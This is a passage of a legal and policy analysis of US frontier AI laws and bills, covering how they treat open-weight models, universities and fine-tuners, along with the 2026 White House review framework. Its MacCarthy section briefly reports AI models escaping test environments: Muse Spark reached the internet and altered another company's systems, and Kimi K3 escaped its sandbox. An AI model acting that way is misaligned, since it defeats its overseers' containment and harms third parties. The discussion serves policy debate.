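California and Illinois have no equivalent exemption. But under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sharing a model mainly so that others can research, develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so the company does not need to publish a transparency report first. California and New York have similar wording, but they mention only development and evaluation. The Illinois wording therefore more clearly covers a university that wants to study how an unreleased model works internally, without testing it for the company.

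Suppose a non-profit laboratory with revenues of $300 million trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. Its main duties are to:

- publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with contact details;
- report critical safety incidents;
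- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk;
- in California and Illinois, respect the rights of employees who report serious dangers.

The report can be part of a model card, the short description that open developers usually publish anyway. The attorneys general can seek civil penalties only from large developers, so the laboratory would face little enforcement if it ignored the first three duties. An employee could still sue it in California for retaliation.

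A large developer has to do much more. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state. New York and Illinois also require it to file the disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs, and Illinois requires the annual audit.

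The revenue threshold could put a university in this second group. Large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and the laws refer to all "gross revenues", not only those from AI. A private university that trained a frontier model could have the same duties as Google, while a start-up with ten times the university's AI budget but few sales would have only the basic ones. The threshold may help small commercial rivals, but it is a poor way to identify academics.

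State universities may fall outside the New York and Illinois laws. Both laws apply to a "person", which they define with a list of private bodies that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of Illinois could argue that it has no duties under the Illinois law because it is a government body, but a private university such as Northwestern could not.

The laws do not say whether donations to non-profits count as revenue. If they do, a gift of $600 million would make a small laboratory a large developer for the following year. A non-profit that controls a company, or is controlled by one, must also count the company's revenue.

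### Fine-tuning a frontier open-weight model

The three laws count compute cumulatively. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is therefore still a frontier model, however little compute the fine-tuning took, but the person who fine-tuned it is not necessarily a frontier developer.

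In California and New York, the compute used to train the original model almost certainly does not count toward the total of someone who modifies it. Both states' definitions require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Someone who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^22 has used only 10^22. The cumulative count mainly stops the original developer from avoiding the threshold by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones.

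Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois's law is less clear because legislators shortened the definition. A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one, and those specifications include compute from the original training run. The natural reading is still that the developer must itself use the required compute. But a regulator could argue that a fine-tuner is training a frontier model and that the original compute counts toward the total.

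Under that reading, a bank with revenues above $500 million that fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model for its own staff would need a catastrophic-risk framework and an annual audit. That result is strange enough to give a court good reason to reject the reading, though a cautious company might want the state to confirm the narrower one first.

Suppose the open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Under the various rules, someone who trained it further would be in the following position:

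| Compute added | SB 1047 | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Not a developer | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, costing $40 million | Developer | Not a frontier developer | Probably not a frontier developer |
| 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing $120 million | Developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

For comparison, the European Commission's one-third test would make someone who modifies a model a provider at about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The American laws in force are therefore more lenient toward people who modify open models than SB 1047 or the EU rules. Someone who cheaply removes a frontier model's refusals and republishes it has no duties under the California or New York law, and probably none in Illinois.

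### Changes to other California bills in 2026

Open-source developers have had more success with laws on other subjects. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how they changed California's approach to checking users' ages. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, AB 1043, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or date of birth at account setup and to pass an age range to applications. This suits Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, some of which have no central accounts. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code.

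Legislators responded with a follow-up bill, AB 1856, which clarifies that the duties apply to complete consumer applications and operating systems, not to the software components inside them. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted similar wording.

This exemption depends on the licence, and the frontier laws have no equivalent. The wording Slater quotes is less strict than the Open Source Initiative's definition because it doesn't require permission to use the software for any purpose. Slater argues that a developer's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls, and does not conclude that open projects should always be exempt. The amendment that limited SB 1047's shutdown duty followed the same principle.

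A second dispute concerned California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, and a bill to amend it, SB 1000. The Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to mark AI-generated content. If a licensee alters a generator so that it can no longer mark content, the provider must revoke the licence. Open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable, so GitHub joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for amendments.

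The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, accused the companies of deliberately misunderstanding these licences. It pointed out that none of the companies had released a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that the widely used General Public License already deals with conflicting legal duties. Under that licence, anyone who cannot meet both its terms and their other legal obligations may not distribute the software.

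The Conservancy's first point is a fair reason to doubt how much the companies had at stake. The second doesn't fully answer them, because a rule about when someone may distribute software does not give the original developer the power to revoke a licence. Apache 2.0, for example, expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable, so a developer who had released a generator under it could not easily obey an order to revoke one user's licence.

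## The White House review of 2026 and its exemption for open weights

California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to open-weight and closed models alike. In August 2026, however, the federal government reportedly exempted open-weight models from its new pre-release review of powerful models. The review would cover a model whose developer sells access to it, but not an equally capable model whose developer publishes the weights. None of the earlier American laws and proposals exempted open weights so directly, but the exact terms are uncertain because the White House has kept them secret.

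### Federal policy before 2026

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to report on the risks and benefits of models with public weights.

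The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published that report in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report examined marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information make possible. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew.

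President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was much more favorable to open models. It argued that they let start-ups avoid depending on one supplier, let businesses keep sensitive data in-house, and give academics the access they need for rigorous experiments. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, for example by helping researchers get computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt the models. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) notes the plan's emphasis on export controls, which the administration used against an American AI company a year later.

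Neither document proposed exempting open models from testing. Under the Action Plan, CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and the NTIA's advice depends on officials knowing what open models can do. Testing them before release would be one of the best ways to find out.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump cancelled a planned signing of the executive order in May because he disliked the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On 2 June he signed a new version, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

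The order gave several departments 60 days to set up two things. The first was a classified set of benchmarks for how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold depends on one dangerous capability, whereas most earlier rules and bills used training compute.

The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would qualify. If so, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the two would choose together. These partners would get the model early so they could use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

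The order doesn't mention open weights. Since its threshold depends on what a model can do, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities could qualify as a covered frontier model. The exemption comes from the later framework.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. This protection is narrow because it limits only that section, and another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could still use export controls, for instance.

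### What is known about the framework

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day, officials went through it with staff from the leading AI companies. Public knowledge of the exemption comes from people who attended or heard about these discussions.

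According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and it explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. In the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reported that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts open models from American companies. In POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cited three unnamed people who also described an exemption for open models.

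| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The review is voluntary | Text of the June order |
| The government gets access for up to 30 days before trusted partners do | Text of the June order |
| The NSA director decides which models qualify, using classified tests | Text of the June order |
| Officials finished the framework on time | A White House official, quoted by Axios |
| Open models are exempt | Unnamed sources in Axios, Ramkumar and Dahlkamp and colleagues |
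| The exemption is for American companies' open models | Unnamed sources in Ramkumar |
| The framework does not restrict open models after release | Unnamed sources in Axios |

The three reports agree on the exemption, which makes it fairly credible. But they all followed the same day of meetings, so their sources may have been repeating the same briefing. The exemption's wording is less certain than the general policy, and a lawyer advising an open-weight developer would have no text to quote.

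The White House has resisted pressure to publish the framework's text. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for it, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) in the Daily Signal. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation organised the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), which urged Trump to release it. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no official text appears to have come out since.

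Even the people briefed on the framework did not know exactly what "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" meant. Mitchell and Ramkumar describe open models as ones people can download and customise, but neither gives the framework's own definition, so it is unclear whether a licence that caps users, as Llama's does, would qualify. The European Commission's guidelines settle that question in several pages.

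The timing of release raises another problem. Suppose an American company sells access to a powerful model for three months and then publishes the weights. If the exemption depends on the company's plans, the company could skip the review by promising to publish and then change its mind. If the exemption starts only when the weights are public, the company would have to submit the model first, and the exemption would be of little use. A published framework could deal with this in a sentence or two.

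None of these accounts mentions a separate exemption for universities. A university that publishes weights would presumably benefit from the exemption for open models, although Ramkumar describes it as covering companies. A university that kept a state-of-the-art hacking model private could be asked to submit it, because it would be a closed American model. Universities are unlikely to train such a model for now, because their training runs are far from the frontier. The exemption matters more to academics as users, because it avoids a delay in getting open-weight models to study.

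### The argument that the review is a licence in practice

The June order's promise not to create a licence has not persuaded its critics. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that no single step created a licence. Its case rests on what happened in this order:

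- On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public access.
- On 26 June, OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested, with partners it had identified to officials. The administration reportedly gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.
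- In early August, the administration finished the framework but kept it secret.

Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. The delay lasted 12 days. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI, having seen what happened to Anthropic, could hardly treat the request as optional. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety problems emerged later.

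Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, reached a similar conclusion, describing a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A think tank that wants more regulation agrees with him, which makes the charge harder to dismiss as partisan.

The GPT-5.6 case is good evidence that a leading company waited for official consent it did not legally need. The Anthropic case shows that the government can take a model off the market, but it is weaker evidence about the review. The Commerce Department acted about seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so its controls cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join it. The controls also worked more like a product recall than a refused licence. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against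 Mythos may have been legitimate. In no public case has the government refused a release after a review or penalised a company for skipping one.

For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the review probably works as an approval rule, because they have good reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it. That effect depends on how the administration behaves and could change without a new law. Ramkumar's sources thought that SpaceX and Meta might not have to submit even their closed models, since these were less advanced.

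If companies can really ignore the review, open-weight developers gain almost nothing from the exemption. If the review works as a licence, they avoid a wait of up to 30 days and the risk that officials informally ask for more time. They also avoid the conditions Axios reported, under which developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

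The exemption may not protect open models from the government power behind the review. The framework reportedly says only that it does not itself restrict open models after release, so other laws could still be used. American export rules would be hard to use against published weights because they generally do not cover technology that is already public, but the Commerce Department could try to act before publication. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review whenever an administration restricts a model, including an open-weight one.

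Some open-weight developers also see a disadvantage in being exempt. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Letting them do so would address much of this worry with little downside.

### Reasons for exempting open weights

The White House has not publicly explained the exemption. Supporters mainly argue that the United States needs cheap open models of its own, because otherwise American companies will build on Chinese ones.

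Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes models, led a campaign for open weights in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* lists Meta, Mistral and the start-ups Reflection and Arcee AI among the signatories. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open models to the open-source software that large technology companies and the American military rely on. It argues that a single frontier model matters less to American leadership than an open ecosystem that spreads through the whole economy.

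The signatories had some reason to worry about China. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model released in June, scored 47.7 on an intelligence index from the company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 53.9.

The campaign may have influenced the framework. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August meeting. Nvidia staff then took part in the talks, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This shows that Nvidia had access, but not that it wrote or secured the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wants more American open models. However, the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security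 omits open-weight AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

Competition with China is a good reason to support American open models, but a weaker reason to exempt them from this review. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. A model behind the state of the art in hacking would fall below the review's threshold anyway. The exemption therefore changes the outcome only for an open model that reaches the threshold, which is the kind the order was meant to cover.

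Open-weight developers could reply that nobody outside the government knows where the threshold is. An exemption spares a small company from guessing whether its next release will qualify. That is a benefit, but the government could also provide it by privately telling developers whether their models qualify, which the June order already allows.

The other argument is that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards, so the model a criminal runs would differ from the one officials approved. This is a serious objection to testing whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a much weaker one to the benchmarks in the June order, which measure how well a model can hack. Testers can also remove the refusals themselves before testing, as the Apertus team did.

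### MacCarthy's case for including open models

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes the exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He agrees with Nvidia that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign "overshot its mark" when it also won an exemption from review. In his view, a company should reduce a model's foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release, and its business decision to publish the weights should not change that duty.

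MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, gained internet access during a security test because an outside testing company had set the test up wrongly. It then altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. He says it makes no sense for the newer version to skip testing just because anyone will be able to download it.

The example works well as an argument about principle but less well as evidence about the actual framework, because Meta's closed models might not have been advanced enough for the review either. MacCarthy also acknowledges that some of the most disturbing incidents involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 as evidence that open models can misbehave in the same way. It escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

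MacCarthy accepts that users can strip the safeguards from open models. He cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and got an answer. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its outputs, and nobody concludes that closed models should go without them. The comparison understates the difference between open and closed models, because a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers keeps control of the model. The case for testing capabilities directly is stronger and does not depend on this comparison.

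MacCarthy also argues that a review needs consequences, so the government should ban models that fail. Critics say a ban would stop only law-abiding users, since copies spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He says a ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold.

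That would keep most businesses away from the model but would do less to stop a determined attacker who already has a copy. The ban would work best if the review came before publication, when no public copies exist. MacCarthy's proposal is much closer to a licence than the June order is. He wants Congress to make it mandatory, and some of the bills introduced since then would partly do so.

### Foreign open-weight models

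The reports differ on how the framework treats foreign models. Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models from American companies, while Axios and POLITICO describe one for open models generally. A Chinese open-weight model falls outside the review under either account, because the framework covers only closed models and, according to Ramkumar, only American ones.

Nolan points out that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American review would be difficult to apply to them anyway, because their developers have little reason to give the NSA early access and a request from the American government would not be enough to delay a release in China.

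The difference between American and foreign models could matter more outside the review. Administration officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in response to claims that Chinese developers had trained them on the outputs of American models. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington was weighing a ban. If the exemption names only American companies, officials could restrict Chinese models without appearing to contradict their own framework.

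MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass the review before it could enter the American market. He thinks this would give the United States more leverage in safety talks with China. The requirement would also remove an oddity of the current policy, under which OpenAI may have to wait a month while an American company can download a comparable Chinese model on the day it comes out.

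### The September Accord and the December deadlines

Administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework, according to Mitchell's sources. There is no public sign that they have done so.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing at the companies, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu does not mention any change to the government's review or its exemption for open weights.

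In December, the White House announced a 31 December deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves and do not give the government a new right to test open models.

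The Accord could still affect some open-weight releases, because Meta and Nvidia signed it and both publish weights. If their auditors examine all their powerful models, an open model could get an outside check that the August framework does not require. But the auditors would answer to the companies, and the government could not use the Accord to stop a release. Reflection and Arcee AI did not sign, so neither the review nor the audits cover their open models.

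## Approval bills before Congress in late 2026

None of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 is reported to copy the White House's exemption for open weights. They differ in what a developer would have to do before publishing a model:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte, Franklin and Trahan in July; Trahan's revision since | Senator Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
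| Before release | Publish a report on the model | Obtain approval | Pass government testing and meet federal standards |
| Who checks | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

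### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

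Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft closely followed the state laws but added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", the lowest tier. A university or non-profit with little income could therefore have been exempt.

Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with Rep. Trahan among the original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill dropped the revenue threshold from the lowest tier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office defines a frontier developer as any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

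Money matters only for the two higher tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual audit, register and pay a fee |
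| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A developer moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the AI spending thresholds. This fixes a flaw in the state laws, which could treat a university as a large developer because of its tuition and hospital income. Suppose a university takes in $6 billion a year and spends $200 million on AI over three years, including on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its revenue is far above the highest threshold, but its AI spending keeps it in the lowest tier.

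The same rule helps open-weight start-ups, perhaps more than the drafters intended. A company that gives its models away may have little revenue, because money from investors does not normally count. One that spent $3 billion on training and earned $20 million over three years would have only the basic duties, although its model could be as capable as one from Google. Meta could not benefit, because its advertising revenue counts.

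#### What a developer must do before publishing weights

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as the state laws do, so publishing weights counts as deployment. An open-weight developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release. The report contains much the same basic information as the state laws require, along with any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its safety framework.

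Developers in the lowest tier do not need a safety framework, so their reports may contain no risk assessment. A non-profit could train a model above the threshold, test it only for speed and accuracy, and publish the weights with a page or two of basic information. It would still have to report any serious incident it learned about later.

The bill addresses companies that sell access to a model before they publish its weights. It lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, which requires a new transparency report, but the change must also be significant and make an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company could argue that publishing the weights of a weak or outdated model does not meet that condition. The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria.

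The report gives officials very little time to act, because a developer may post it at the same time as the weights. The government could first learn of a dangerous release when people are already downloading it. The highest tier has some protection, because a verifier has continuing access to the company and must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. But a verifier that finds one the day before release could still meet that deadline by reporting it two days after the weights are public.

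The July bill is therefore not an approval rule. Like New York's, its disclosure statement for large developers identifies only the company and its owners. The government licenses the verifiers, and a verifier's criticism does not by itself stop a release.

#### What the bill offers researchers

The July text does not exempt universities, academic research or open weights. Its most useful provision for researchers is its definition of deployment, which excludes making a model available to someone else "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Two universities could therefore exchange the weights of an unfinished model without publishing a report.

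The limit would not protect a university that posts weights for everyone. The university might want other academics to evaluate the model, but companies could download it for their products on the same day. A university could avoid the report by instead giving access to named researchers who agree to use the model for evaluation, but it would lose some of the openness that makes published weights useful.

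Researchers who study a model's effects on people are less clearly covered. An experiment that measures how well a model persuades voters probably evaluates the model, but a psychology experiment that uses the model only to write its materials does not. The Illinois law is safer for these researchers because it also mentions research.

The bill would also create work for independent experts, but it would not give academics a general right to examine frontier models. A university could apply to be licensed as a verifier, but it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. That could be difficult for a department that depends on AI companies for grants or computing power.

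As in Illinois, the wording leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuners must count the compute used to train the original model, though the natural reading is again that they need not. But a mistake would cost much more than under the state laws, which impose civil penalties only on large developers. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules.

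The regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. This prevents it from extending coverage to universities and small open-weight developers by regulation. The limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's instruction to set the thresholds so that they cover everyone whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better training methods made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the regulator would see the problem in its two-yearly review but would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

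#### Incidents involving an open model

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also fits open weights imperfectly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers require no actual harm. One is accessing or modifying a model's weights without authorisation. Another is "loss of control", which the bill does not define.

Nobody needs special authorisation to download an open-weight model, and an open-source licence permits changes. But a developer whose own licence forbids certain changes might have to report a user who makes them anyway. An open-weight developer also loses control of the copies in the ordinary sense, but that can hardly count as an incident every time. The regulator could fix this by limiting "loss of control" to models that also escape their users' control.

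#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Anyone who violates an order that binds them faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator faces up to ten years in prison.

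Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. It covers later models trained substantially on the original's outputs too. At first sight, this applies to every university that has downloaded and adapted the weights.

Under a separate clause, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A university that fine-tuned a downloaded copy could argue that it may continue, unless it is in a joint project with the developer. A website that hosts the weights for the developer might be bound once it receives notice, which would let the government stop the main source of downloads.

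The bill gives open-weight developers one protection against less formal pressure. It makes these orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose or enforce an informal demand for delay. They could still act on other grounds, and a company that wants good relations with the government might agree to wait anyway.

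#### The revised version

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk, and Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as its targets. If New York could no longer enforce the duties in its law, its exemption for universities would have become irrelevant. Under the revision, a university in New York could be exempt from the state law and still have to publish the federal report.

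Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. They report no new exemption for research or open weights.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as "a full-on licensing regime for advanced AI models", under which developers would need approval before releasing a model. In their view, it would put the White House's current practice into law. The bill would be a large change for open weights, because the White House framework reportedly excludes them.

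The bill relies on independent verification organisations for its evaluations. Schiff had already praised the idea in September. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for truly independent monitors within AI companies and wanted the law to require all companies to have them. According to its announcement, distributed by Targeted News Service, the bill concerns "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

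Neither the announcement's opening nor Hashim and colleagues' account gives a compute threshold, a rule for derivative models or an exemption for researchers. If the bill requires approval only for release, it would work as a deployment licence. A university would then need approval only to publish its weights, unless the bill treats academic publication differently.

The approval criteria would matter more to open developers than the need to get approval. If approval depended on testing what a model can do with its refusals removed, a developer could publish any model that lacked dangerous abilities. Developers could not meet a requirement to monitor users or withdraw a model once they had published it, which was the problem with the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

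### The SAFE AI Act and the future of open weights

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), promises civil penalties, emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and federal rules that states may exceed. It does not mention open weights or academic research. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text.

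The draft goes further than the other bills in several ways, according to Hashim and colleagues. Government evaluators working inside AI companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight.

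The rule on internal deployment could affect a university that never releases anything, because a laboratory that trained a covered model might need government testing before letting its own staff use it. Maloy spoke of "the companies building the most powerful AI systems", so the sponsors were probably not thinking of universities. A clause saying that studying a model does not count as deploying it would remove the doubt.

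#### Whether the draft would end open-weight release

The SAFE draft could threaten the release of some open-weight models, because it combines compulsory standards with a power to block models and liability for what they do. But it seems unlikely to end open-weight release altogether, because its sponsors describe it as a law for frontier models and most open models are well behind the frontier. Hashim and colleagues also do not report a ban on publishing weights.

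The charge is stronger for open frontier models. If the standards require safeguards that still work after someone alters the model, no current open-weight model could reliably meet them. If the standards concern dangerous capabilities, a developer could comply by training a model without those capabilities, for instance by leaving certain biological data out of its training text. The bill could therefore permit or prevent open release, depending on standards that officials would write later.

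Liability could discourage developers from releasing models even when officials allow it. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An open-weight developer cannot monitor or stop such actions, and the disclaimer in its licence would offer little protection because the person harmed never agreed to it.

Suppose a developer publishes a model, someone else fine-tunes it into an agent that trades shares, and the agent breaks into a bank's computers without being asked to. The fine-tuning may have caused the break-in. If the original developer is still liable, few companies would publish a model capable of acting as an agent. The developer's risk is much smaller if responsibility passes to whoever changed the model. The reported wording also seems to exclude a criminal's deliberate use of a model to break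 into the bank, because that action is intended.

The liability rule for derivative models may matter more than the standards. The drafters could limit an open developer's liability to faults the developer could reasonably have found before release. Someone harmed by an altered model would then have to sue the person who altered it, who may be anonymous or unable to pay.

Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. The delay is especially important for open weights, because any model published during those 18 months would stay in circulation after the standards took effect.

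In September, Stan (2026) described a different Senate draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would have let the federal government block models and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

### Whether model weights are speech

A law that requires permission to publish weights could violate the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. The Cato Institute raised this objection to the Center for AI Policy's bill in 2024 but did not explain it. The objection depends first on whether publishing weights is speech. No federal appeals court appears to have decided that, so lawyers rely on cases about computer code.

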